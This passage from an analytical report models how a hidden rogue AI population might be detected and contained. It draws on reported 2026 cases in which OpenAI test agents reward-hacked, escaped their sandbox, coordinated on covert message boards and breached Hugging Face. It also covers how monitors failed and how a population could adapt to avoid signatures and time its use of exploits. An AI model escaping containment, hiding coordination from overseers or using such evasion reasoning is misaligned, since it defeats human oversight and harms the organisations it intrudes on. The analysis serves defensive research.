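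Suppose that one hosting customer in a million is a rogue copy, and that a firm investigates any account with at least a 10% chance of belonging to one. Suppose also that some oddity is 20 times as common in rogue copies' accounts as in other customers' accounts. Seeing it raises the chance from one in a million to about one in 50,000. A second independent oddity of the same strength raises it to about one in 2,500, and a third to about one in 125. A fourth raises it to about 14%, which is enough for the firm to investigate.

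The account would come under investigation at its fourth oddity, but an analyst who tested each oddity separately would find that none of them led to an investigation. They would estimate p as zero, so H would stay at zero and the baseline would predict that the population could go on forever.

Matching accounts against each other has a similar effect, and it grows with the population. Suppose a platform raises an alarm when two accounts share some rare detail, and each pair of the population's accounts has a one in a million chance of triggering it. A hundred accounts form 4,950 pairs, so the chance of an alarm is 0.5%. A thousand accounts form about 500,000 pairs, which gives 39%, and two thousand give 86%. Exposure here grows faster than the number of interactions because doubling the accounts roughly quadruples the pairs. A model with a fixed p per account, estimated from the first hundred,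 would give a thousand accounts about a 5% chance of an alarm.

The signals have to be separate pieces of evidence for this to work. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in science, shows that evidence from independent observations adds up without limit, while evidence from correlated ones levels off. With a correlation of 0.1, no number of observations is worth more than about ten. If the four oddities in the hosting example had a correlation of 0.5, they would be worth 1.6 independent ones, and the chance would reach only about one in 8,000. (The effective sample size is the right tool here, because the question is how much the observations reveal about a single underlying fact.)

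Somebody also has to see the signals together. If the hosting firm sees one oddity, the payment company another and an email provider the other two, none of them has enough to act on. How much it helps to combine signals therefore depends on how concentrated the records are and whether firms share them. Combining signals is more likely to matter for a population that heavily uses one large platform than for one spread across hundreds of small firms.

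### How a simulation of agent containment handled dependence

*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) simulates how an AI agent in a security test might harm an outside organisation, as happened at Hugging Face. For an incident to occur, the agent must take a forbidden shortcut to a better score, get out of its test environment, obtain usable access to another system, keep that access and escape detection, in that order. The probability of an incident is the product of the probabilities of these five steps.

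Ozer and colleagues ran the simulation 100,000 times for each of four sets of defences. With weak controls throughout, 2.5% of runs ended in an incident. Strong network isolation alone reduced that to 1.9%, strong monitoring alone to 1.1%, and strong controls at every layer to 0.3%. The researchers chose the inputs by judgement and did not fit them to data, so these percentages are useful only for comparing the sets of defences.

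The stages in Ozer and colleagues' simulation aren't fully independent, because the agent's capability affects the first four and the weakness of monitoring affects the last two. These shared factors matter a good deal. When both were in their top fifths, the incident rate with weak controls was 6.2%. But the simulation draws the strength of each control separately, so isolation, credentials and monitoring are all weak in the same run only by chance.

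In a real organisation, one mistake can weaken several controls together. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and give the example of a single misconfiguration. Their published rates allow a rough estimate of the effect. If an organisation with strong controls had a 10% chance of a mistake that reduced all of them to weak ones, its incident rate would be 0.9 × 0.301% + 0.1 × 2.498%, or 0.52%, which is 73% higher than the reported figure. The layered defence would still have the lowest incident rate of the four. It would do worse than strong monitoring alone only if the chance of such a mistake exceeded about 36%.

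Ozer and colleagues tested how far their results depended on the numbers they had chosen. They multiplied every coefficient in the model by its own random factor between 0.75 and 1.25, repeated this 300 times, and found that layered controls came out best every time. This supports the ranking. But separate random errors tend to cancel out, so the test can't show what would happen if all the judgements were too optimistic together, which is the kind of error a shared z represents.

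Two other modelling choices limit how useful the simulation is for estimating a rogue population's chance of detection. Capability does not directly affect the detection stage, so a very capable agent is no harder to detect at that stage than a clumsy one. The model also decides detection in a single random draw, so weak signals cannot accumulate, even though Ozer and colleagues advise defenders to correlate behaviour across processes, files, credentials and networks.

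## What changes after the first detection

The cumulative detection probability covers only the first detection. What happens next depends on who detects the population and how they respond. Once somebody has recognised a rogue AI and told others, the population's later interactions become riskier. Its earlier interactions can also expose it, because people can search old records for similar activity. Meanwhile, the population keeps growing until somebody acts.

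### Later interactions become riskier

In the running example, the chance p that a purchase leads to recognition is 0.0001, partly because the hosting firm's staff reach the right conclusion in only one review in twenty. News of a confirmed case would mainly change what reviewers conclude. If they were right half the time, p would rise tenfold, to 0.001. Even if they were right every time, it would rise only to 0.002. To raise it further, the firm would have to flag or review more orders.

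If every p in the example rose tenfold, κ would rise from 0.0063 to 0.063 expected detections per added copy. The illustrative population has about 170 copies on average at the first detection. Before the second, it would typically add another 158 copies over about 29 days if p stayed the same, or about 16 copies over four days at the higher p.

An analyst should raise the estimate of p after a first detection, even if defenders have learned nothing, because the detection weakens any evidence from a long period without detections that the whole population is hard to see. Under the gamma model of shared uncertainty, the first detection multiplies the estimated rate by 1 + 1/k, so the estimate doubles if k = 1 and triples if k = 0.5. It also rules out the possibility that defenders could detect nothing.

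The rise in p depends on someone recognizing that a rogue AI was responsible. If a payment company blocks a card as ordinary fraud, nobody learns anything about rogue AI, but the copy using it can tell that the card no longer works.

### Searching old records

Retrospective linking means using what one detection revealed to find earlier interactions in stored records. Suppose companies have logged 10,000 of a population's interactions, and each had a 0.00001 chance of leading to detection when it happened. That gives 0.1 expected detections, or about a 10% chance of at least one. Now suppose one detection reveals a signature, a feature that the copies' interactions share and other interactions rarely have. A search for the signature that finds just 1% of the 10,000 logged interactions would find 100 of them.

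The probability p rises a thousandfold because the search only has to match a pattern. Before the first detection, p was the chance that somebody with no reason for suspicion would notice an odd record, look into it and think of a rogue AI.

The signature may also match innocent customers. If the same logs hold 100 million ordinary interactions and the signature fits one in 10,000 of them, the search returns 10,000 false matches along with the 100 real ones. Investigators then have to check about a hundred records for each real find. If the signature fits only one in a million, half the matches are real. Searching a big company's logs is therefore not much use unless the signature is very rare among ordinary customers.

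Companies also delete old logs, though this matters less if the population is growing fast. If the population doubles every 30 days, about 87% of all its interactions happened in the last 90 days, so a firm that keeps logs for 90 days still has most of them. If it doubles every 120 days, the same firm has only about 40%. Either way, the firm loses the oldest records, which investigators need to work out where the copies escaped.

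*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) shows how well retrospective linking can work. With Twitter's permission, the team bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants who supplied spammers. They placed orders every two weeks from June 2012 to April 2013 and collected 121,027 accounts. Such accounts typically cost $40 per 1,000, according to the RCMP, Canada's federal police force.

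The researchers knew that every account they had bought was fraudulent, which Twitter could rarely be sure of from its own records. They identified habits that each merchant's accounts shared, then built a program to find existing Twitter accounts with the same habits. It found several million. If "several" means at least three, each account they bought led to about 25 others. SC Magazine reports that the purchases cost just under $5,000 and that Twitter suspended more than 95% of the suspect accounts. Before the study, Twitter had usually acted only after somebody used such accounts to attack other users, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2013).

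The classifier could find only accounts that resembled the ones the team had bought. Thomas and colleagues estimated that the 27 merchants, in the months when they were active, registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. Similarly, a signature taken from copies of one model might miss a second rogue population running a different model.

Defenders can also set out decoys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the security firm Symantec ran one through the summer of 2026 that looked like an exposed AI system. An attacking AI agent sent the decoy its full instructions, which listed more than 70 tools and allowed it to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. People had built this agent to steal computing power and credentials, so it was not part of a rogue AI population, though it resembled one in running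 at its victims' expense.

An agent's full instructions are about as good a signature as an investigator could hope for, because every copy that follows them is likely to behave similarly. Symantec logged more than 127,000 outside requests to its decoy, from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but did not say how many attackers sent them or how many real victims there were. So nobody outside the company can judge how much of the campaign the captured instructions would uncover.

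Decoys also raise p before anyone has a signature. If one in every 1,000 systems the illustrative population broke into were a decoy, and every decoy led to recognition, p for an intrusion would rise from 0.0003 to about 0.0013.

### The German wiki and the searches that followed

The best-documented case of retrospective linking with AI agents began on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that people had almost stopped using. In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found thousands of edits there while searching the web for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. The agents had used the site to exchange answers in a timed research task.

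Reuters broke the story on 4 September, reporting more than 15,000 edits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The researchers' report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 17,000 edits by agents using more than 3,700 names. It traces 98.5% of the edits to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI uses, and concludes that the agents were running inside OpenAI.

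People noticed the activity long before outsiders recognised what it was. The agents first managed to edit the wiki on 24 May, and by 19 June a moderator was deleting their pages. Visitors from internet addresses registered to OpenAI first looked at the pages on 21 June, and a day later the edits almost stopped. Von Arx and Slade Byrd found the pages two months later. They could still read nearly everything because the wiki had kept its edit history, including most of the deleted pages.

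Within hours of the data's publication, other people were using it to find more traces of the agents. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He belongs to Swarmchasers, the group that later identified the agent fleet on Tencent's cloud. By 10 September, its members had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

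One of the additional websites was a wiki that a high-school teacher had set up for chemistry. Agents edited it nearly 30 times from May to July, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Few people would guess that strange edits on a class website came from an AI swarm, but someone searching for known names and phrases found them within days. Slade Byrd told Nolan that the new finds also pointed to activity before and after the period covered by the original report.

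The counts from that week differ. Nolan reports at least 12 additional sites, while ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters count of ten, based on the work of six independent investigators. Axios warns that most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, that much of the material lacked independent confirmation, and that nobody had yet traced most of the new sites to a company.

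Another lead connected the wiki to the July attack on Hugging Face. On 11 September, three people behind a startup called Parse learned that agents from the same swarm had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found stored web links containing code from the attack. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* says that they and their colleagues recovered more than 80,000 pieces of this code within about two weeks. Hugging Face confirmed that the pieces matched its own investigation, but it had not known about the list of links, which had been public for over two months.

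By October, organisations were searching their own systems because of what others had found. Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes one such search by the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia. The Foundation found unapproved edits and millions of automated requests that it attributes to OpenAI's agents, and it thinks the traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI has not independently verified that its agents played any part in the outage. If they did, about five months passed before anyone publicly named a cause.

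These agents were unusually easy to link. About half of the usernames on the German wiki appeared to refer to OpenAI, and most of the evidence was on public websites. A rogue AI population's purchases and accounts would mostly leave traces in private records, which volunteers can't search. We also can't tell from the finds how many sites the searchers missed.

Public records have gaps too. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours following up reports that OpenAI's agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. Using only public data, they found that the agents had also probed the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Mayo Clinic and others. But some of the records they needed had been erased or were inaccessible, so they could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data.

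### Growth during the response

The edits on the German wiki probably stopped so quickly because OpenAI, which ran the agents, intervened. Nobody would have that kind of control over a rogue AI population. To stop one, investigators would have to persuade hosting firms, perhaps in several countries, to close accounts, and its copies would keep running in the meantime.

A population growing at a daily rate g becomes e^(gL) times larger over a response lag of L days. In the invented case with the hosting firm's engineer, the population doubled three times in the 90 days between recognition and joint action, so it grew eightfold.

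A list of known copies also goes out of date. Suppose investigators identify a share f of the copies running on the day of detection, and hosting firms shut down exactly those copies L days later. The population is then e^(gL) − f times the size it was at detection. It has shrunk only if

f > e^(gL) − 1

If a rogue population doubles every 30 days and the shutdown comes 10 days after detection, investigators would have to identify at least 26% of the copies running on the day of detection to keep the population from ending up larger than it was that day. They would need to identify 59% with a lag of 20 days, and all of them with a lag of 30 days. If the lag is longer than one doubling time, the population will be larger after the shutdown than it was at detection, even if investigators found every copy running on the day of detection.

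A signature that still works on the day of the shutdown also catches copies that started after the first detection, so the lag between detection and shutdown does much less damage. This is a strong reason to prefer a signature to a list of accounts.

### How many copies each detection has to remove

A population can survive many detections if each one removes only a few copies. To shrink the population, each detection must remove enough copies that daily losses exceed the number added.

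A population of N copies adds gN copies a day. Acquisitions and upkeep together bring *a*gN + mpN expected detections a day, which equals κgN because κ = *a* + mp/g. If each detection removes R copies on average, the daily change in the population is

gN − RκgN = gN(1 − κR)

The population shrinks only if κR is greater than one, which means that each detection must remove, on average, more than 1/κ copies. In the running example 1/κ is 158, the number of copies the population adds between one detection and the next. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the population, although a detection can't remove 158 copies from a population of 50.

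| Copies removed per detection | What happens to the illustrative population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Doubles every 30 days |
| 50 | Doubles every 44 days |
| 100 | Doubles every 82 days |
| 158 | Stays the same size |
| 300 | Halves every 33 days |

Suppose the illustrative population has reached 10,000 copies and defenders treat every detection as an isolated case. They detect and shut down about ten copies a week, while the population adds more than 1,600. At 20,000 copies, they would detect about twenty a week, only because the population had doubled. Anyone who judged the defence by its number of detections would wrongly think it was improving. Similarly, Facebook removes around a billion fake accounts in some quarters, yet it estimates that 4% or 5% of its active users are still fake.

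Linking makes R large. Suppose each detection leads investigators to a fixed share f of all copies, so that R = fN. The population then shrinks only when N is above 1/(κf). If each detection exposes 10% of the copies, the illustrative population grows to about 1,580 copies and then fluctuates around that size. The population levels off at about 15,800 if each detection exposes 1%, and at about 320 if each exposes half.

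Partial linking is therefore more likely to cap a population than to destroy it, because detections below the cap are too rare to offset growth. This is only true on average, and a few unlucky detections in a row could easily wipe out a small population. If linking exposes every copy and hosting firms act at once, the first detection ends the population whatever its size.

Because the condition depends on κ times R, raising p has the same effect as removing more copies each time. If every p rose tenfold, a detection would need to remove 16 copies instead of 158. A government could therefore train reviewers to recognise rogue AI or help investigators link accounts, whichever was cheaper. Faster growth raises the original threshold, from 158 copies to 332 if the population doubles every seven days.

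### How much adaptation helps a hidden population

A population can also change its behaviour after a detection. On the German wiki, one agent noticed that a moderator was deleting pages, told the rest of the swarm, and made a backup page for them to use.

Twitter's account merchants also recovered quickly. Just after the mass suspension, Thomas and colleagues bought more accounts and found that Twitter had already suspended 90% of them. Two weeks later, it had suspended only 54% of a new batch, presumably in part because the merchants had replaced old stock with new.

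Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev of the University of Michigan modelled the choice from the attacker's side in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). They asked when somebody who holds a secret way into other people's systems should use it. The answer depends on two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that the method will still work in the next period if its holder leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if the holder uses it now. If V is the value of still having the method next period, using it now for an immediate gain G is worthwhile only if

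G + SV > PV, or G > (P − S)V

For illustration, let V be 10, P be 0.9 and S be 0.3. The holder should then use the method only for a gain of more than 6. If defenders get better at sharing what they see, S might fall to 0.1, and the holder should wait for a gain of more than 8. If defenders instead get better at finding and fixing flaws before anyone uses them, P might fall to 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 2. So sharing gives attackers a reason to hold back, while fixing flaws gives them a reason to hurry. (In a full calculation V would fall too, because the method would be worth less to own.)

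A growing rogue AI population is less free than a government to hold back a secret method for years until a crisis, because it constantly needs more machines and accounts. Each use gives defenders another chance to learn the method. The population could still fall back on ordinary purchases, which require no secret method.

Secret methods can last a long time if nobody sees them in use. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied just over 200 zero-day exploits, attacks that rely on flaws unknown to the software's maker. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they found that the average exploit survived 6.9 years after it was first discovered. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. They estimated that other people would find and disclose only about 5.7% of the flaws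 in a stockpile within one year.

The data on how long software flaws stay secret end in 2016, before AI systems could search for them, so flaws probably stay secret for less time now. But if the old figures are still roughly right, defenders can't count on a hidden population losing its methods of intrusion just because time passes. Catching the population using a method would help defenders far more, though a published flaw still works on every machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

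### When the race favours defenders

Suppose the population adapts so well that each signature works for only one sweep, a coordinated search and shutdown, and defenders then need T days to find another. If each sweep removes a share f of the copies, the population shrinks over time only if

f > 1 − e^(−gT)

If the population doubles every 30 days, a sweep every 10 days has to remove at least 21% of the copies to stop it from growing. A sweep every 30 days has to remove half, and a sweep every 90 days about 88%. The population would recover from a 95% removal, as in Twitter's mass suspension, in only about 130 days.

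Whether defenders can keep that up depends on what the signature consists of. Names and stock phrases, like those that gave away the agents on the German wiki, are easy to change. Habits that come from a model's weights are probably much harder to change, and every copy shares them. Adaptation also protects only future interactions, because the hosting firm still has logs of earlier ones. A signature that no longer matches new accounts may still lead investigators to old accounts that the copies are using.

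Defenders have the advantage when the copies share ingrained habits and a few large companies hold most of the records. The advantage shifts to the population if it grows quickly compared with the time defenders take to respond, or if the records are scattered among firms that don't share information.

### What keeps organisations from sharing

How much a discovery reduces the population depends on how many firms learn of it. Suppose 1,000 copies are spread evenly across 20 hosting firms, with 50 at each, and one firm discovers a signature that identifies 60% of the copies at any firm that searches for it. If only that firm uses the signature, it removes 30 copies, which slows the population slightly but is far below the 158 that the running example requires. If six firms use it, they remove 180, and if all 20 use it, they remove 600, more than half the population.

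The firm that makes the discovery has little incentive to share it, because it pays for the investigation while the other nineteen firms get most of the benefit. The Wikimedia Foundation, which did publish its findings, complained about how much effort it took to investigate the activity and work out who was behind it.

Companies may also fear legal consequences. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), 15 Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI in August 2026 that its systems' break-ins at other firms might have been illegal, and told it to keep its records of them. That instruction helps retrospective linking, which is impossible if companies delete their records. It also shows other developers that a full public account of an incident might later be used as evidence against them.

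Reuters reported that OpenAI learned about the German wiki weeks before the public did and said nothing, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so didn't belong in a report on it. That may be a fair description of the report's scope, but outsiders started finding other sites within hours of the wiki data becoming public, and they could have started in June if the data had been public then.

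Caution is also reasonable because logs contain personal information about ordinary users, and publishing a signature shows the people or agents it describes what to change. Swarm traces removed credentials and personal details from its published data and withheld the names of the services involved, partly at Hugging Face's request. Firms could avoid some of these problems by sharing signatures only with one another. But volunteers with no connection to the industry made many of the finds in September, which they could do because Von Arx and Slade Byrd had made the data public.

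Some politicians want to make disclosure compulsory. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI's silence proved the need for mandatory requirements. OpenAI has promised its own framework for disclosing similar events. A legal duty to disclose would have applied to OpenAI in June, when its staff had apparently seen the wiki, but it would not have helped Wikimedia in May, when one of its services partly failed and nobody had publicly linked the failure to AI agents.

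## Testing the estimate against the AI agent intrusions of 2026

Testing the method requires a case in which AI agents dealt with outsiders, somebody detected them, and enough records survived to count what happened. The best case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could attack software, on machines that should have had no route to the internet. Agents running two of the models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test.

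Two organisations had chances to notice these agents over ten weeks, and both have published dated accounts. However, the agents weren't a rogue AI population.

### OpenAI's chances, from May to July

OpenAI let its agents install software from an internal package server. On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on that server asking other agents for a file it needed. The next day other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, which turned the server into an unauthorised message board. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists four times when someone at the company or its monitoring software noticed something.

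| Date | What came to notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and advised that the test could continue |
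| 4–5 July | The package server failed under the agents' activity, and an alert fired | Responders found that the agents had administrator-level control, and rebuilt the server |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged odd activity by accounts linked to the server | Responders began stopping the tests that day and made the connection to Hugging Face the next |

Strictly, these aren't interactions, because OpenAI developed the agents. They are still useful because they show, in more detail than any outsider's records, the gap between noticing something and recognizing what it is.

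OpenAI's staff already knew that an AI was involved. The team in late May was watching an agent, and the responders on 27 June knew that agents were using the server to talk to one another and to reach other parts of the network. They did not conclude that the agents were out of control. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

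On 5 July OpenAI took the forceful step of rebuilding the server without understanding the problem. The rebuild wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

One of the four occasions led to full recognition, which suggests a 25% chance that a noticed anomaly leads somebody to the right conclusion. That is higher than the 5% assumed for a hosting firm's reviews in the running example, but with so few cases, the 95% range runs from under 1% to about 81%. The occasions also weren't independent. The people who handled the alert in June might well have stopped the test if the team that saw the message board in May had told them about it.

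### What Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company uses a language model to sort security signals, and it detected the intrusion from a combination of these signals. Its staff then used AI to analyse the intruder's recorded actions in hours instead of days.

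So Hugging Face recognised an AI agent within about three days of noticing the intrusion, but nothing in its disclosure suggests that anyone there suspected a rogue AI with no human directing it. It wrote about an attacker who might be using either a hacked commercial model or a freely available one, and it reported the incident to law enforcement.

OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, while following up the 19 July alert, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its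 own investigation.

It therefore took evidence from both companies to fully recognize what had happened. A firm that caught a rogue population's intrusion could identify an AI agent, as Hugging Face did, but no developer would be investigating the same agents on its own machines, so the firm might go on believing that a human criminal was behind the intrusion.

### One detection in 17,600 actions

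Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to its technical timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. If each action counts as one interaction and the alarm is the only detection, the estimate of p is 1/17,600, or about 0.00006.

A single detection gives only a rough estimate of p. Because the count ended at the detection, the plausible values of p are those that make a wait of 17,600 actions unsurprising. If p were 0.0000014, there would be only a 2.5% chance of a detection within that many actions. If p were 0.00021, there would be only a 2.5% chance of going that long without one. The 95% range is therefore about 0.0000014 to 0.00021, a factor of roughly 150.

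That range assumes that the unit to count is an action, but it could just as well be a cluster of actions or an agent. The number of agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the July tests had used the message board, and that about 700 of those had joined the attack.

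| Unit | Number up to the detection | Estimated p | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered action | 17,600 | 0.00006 | 0.000001 to 0.0002 |
| Cluster of actions | 6,280 | 0.00016 | 0.000004 to 0.0006 |
| Agent in the attack | 700 | 0.0014 | 0.00004 to 0.005 |
| Whole intrusion | 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 1 |

All four rows describe the same event. The first three give the same estimate for an exact repeat of it, but different estimates for anything else. Suppose a future intrusion involves 100 agents that take 35,200 actions in total. Counting by action gives 2 expected detections and an 86% chance of detection, while counting by agent gives 0.14 expected detections and a 13% chance.

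A single case can't show which unit is right, but what the defenders examined favours counting actions over agents. Hugging Face's software checked signals from its own systems and could not distinguish those produced by one agent from those produced by 700. The agents were also far from being 700 separate chances of detection. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 active on the message board during the attack, and over 90% of them quickly joined in, so they shared habits of the kind that act as a common cause.

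Another option is to count by organisation. Axios reports that the agents also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and an account belonging to a user of a service OpenAI hasn't named. Investigators found both intrusions while tracing the attack on Hugging Face. Of the three victims, only Hugging Face is publicly known to have raised the alarm itself.

The 0.0003 in the running example is the chance that a whole intrusion leads to recognition, so none of the per-action figures can replace it. But the per-action rate can be used to adjust roughly for the size of an intrusion. If p stays at 0.00006, an intrusion of 1,000 actions has about a 6% chance of being noticed, and one of 100 actions has about a 0.6% chance.

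Those figures look much too low compared with Picus Security's finding that 14% of simulated attacks raise an alert, which is more than 2,000 times the rate per action at Hugging Face. The main reason is probably that Picus counts every alert, read or unread, while the Hugging Face figure counts one alarm that people acted on. Many of the 17,600 actions also took place where Hugging Face could not have seen them.

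### When the first alert fired

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the 17,600 actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, and the last of them came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. The formula needs the number of actions before the first alert, which must be smaller than 17,600.

Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give a time for the first alert. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. noze gives the number of recovered actions for each day: 3,779 on Thursday 9 July, 1,135 on Friday, 7,677 on Saturday, 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. If the first alert came on Monday before 14:14, the agents had taken between 16,500 and 17,600 actions by then, so the estimate of p hardly changes.

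The estimate of p changes a bit more if the analyst leaves out actions that Hugging Face had no chance of seeing. On Thursday and Friday the agents were mostly getting out of OpenAI's systems, setting up on other companies' machines and gathering information. By OpenAI's account, they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday. Counting from Saturday leaves about 12,700 actions, which gives a p of about 0.00008.

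Even that total includes the agents' work on the Modal customer's application, which they used as a base. Hugging Face couldn't watch that machine during the attack. It retrieved some of the logs while fighting the intrusion and used them to reconstruct the list of actions. If only half of the 12,700 actions touched Hugging Face's own systems (an illustrative guess), p would be about 0.00016.

The choice of what counts as an alert matters more than any of this. According to noze's summary of the technical timeline, several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals during the attack, but the company did not take them seriously enough, and nobody put them together in time. If detection means the first signal from any software, it may have happened on Saturday morning. If that signal had come after 1,000 visible actions, for example, p would be 0.001, about 18 times the headline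 figure. This would be the chance that software notices an action, while the chance that a person learns of it and responds would still be close to one in 17,600.

### Where a constant p goes wrong

The alarm seems to have come on Monday, which had only 9% of the actions from the start of the breach onwards. If every action had the same chance of raising the alarm, it would most likely have come on Saturday, which had 60%.

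Something with a 9% chance happens fairly often, so this doesn't refute the model, but a more natural explanation is that people were back at work on Monday. Hugging Face says it has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend made a difference. An analyst who counted only actions would treat the weekend's 11,600 as ten times as much exposure as Monday's 1,130, when they may have carried less.

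The alarm also came from a combination of signals, like the four oddities in the hosting example. When signals add up, the chance that the next action exposes the agents depends on how many signals have already accumulated, so an average over the whole attack misstates that chance at both the start and the end.

More activity doesn't always help defenders. Most of the agents' actions failed, and according to Hugging Face's timeline, the thousands of failures hid the few actions that worked. Each failure gave defenders another signal but also added to what they had to sort through. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the defender has software that can connect the signals.

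The independence assumption fails more completely on OpenAI's side of the case. Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, from a different kind of activity. OpenAI has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests, so no number of messages could have set it off. The 70,000 messages therefore count as one trial of whether the monitor was on. The rule of three would put p below about 0.00004 per message with 95% confidence only if they were 70,000 independent trials.

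The amount of exposure can also change for reasons unrelated to defence. Wijk and colleagues don't know why many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators of the attack that they identified. Activity at Hugging Face fell by half that day. If the rest of the runs had ended too, Hugging Face's staff would have come back on Monday to an attack that was already over, with only old signals to alert them.

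### Would OpenAI's monitor have caught them sooner?

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it had deployed by late August would have alerted its security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems". The published timeline allows a partial check of this claim about detection probability.

The breach began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the alert would have had to come by the same time on 10 July. The agents had regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July. They had a working message board that afternoon, and by the morning of 9 July they were running their own code on the Modal customer's application. The monitor therefore had more than 52 hours of forbidden activity to detect before the deadline. The timing is plausible because the agents were often blunt in their reasoning about what they were doing.

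The claim is weaker evidence of what the monitor would catch next time. OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and it had used hindsight to make its review better at finding this kind of behaviour. It has published no false-alarm rate with the claim, and a monitor that watches tens of thousands of agents could produce more alerts than its users could review. No one outside the company has confirmed the claim. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

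The investigation by Wijk and colleagues had other limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They give the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. With either starting date, their work can't show why nobody acted on what the internal team saw in May. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

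An alert alone wouldn't have been enough, as the events of 27 June showed. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If a similar rule had been in force and the monitor had worked as OpenAI says, at least 12,700 of the 17,600 recovered actions (72%) would not have happened.

The response to the alert of 19 July was slower. The alert fired at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents took control of more of OpenAI's research systems. The company reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

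The last known shutdown came ten days after the alert, on machines that OpenAI owned. A rogue population that doubles every 30 days would grow by 26% in that time.

A reasoning monitor would be little help against a rogue AI population. It works because the developer runs the model and can read what the model writes to itself, whereas a hosting firm or payment company sees only what a copy does.

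### How other cases compare

In the AISI tests from the summer, about 8% of the runs (10 of 122) included an out-of-scope action, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. This rate measures how often the agents did something an outsider might notice, but not how often an outsider would notice it.

One outsider, the software maintainer who rejected an agent's malicious code, did react, but rejecting code doesn't require knowing who or what wrote it. OpenAI has said that the incidents involving AISI and the security company Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. An analyst can therefore count them as different events, though similar models may have produced similar behaviour.

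The table compares these cases with the German wiki and Wikimedia cases, where the delays were much longer. Each recognition time is measured from the first known activity in that place.

| Case | Actions or runs | Who noticed first | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
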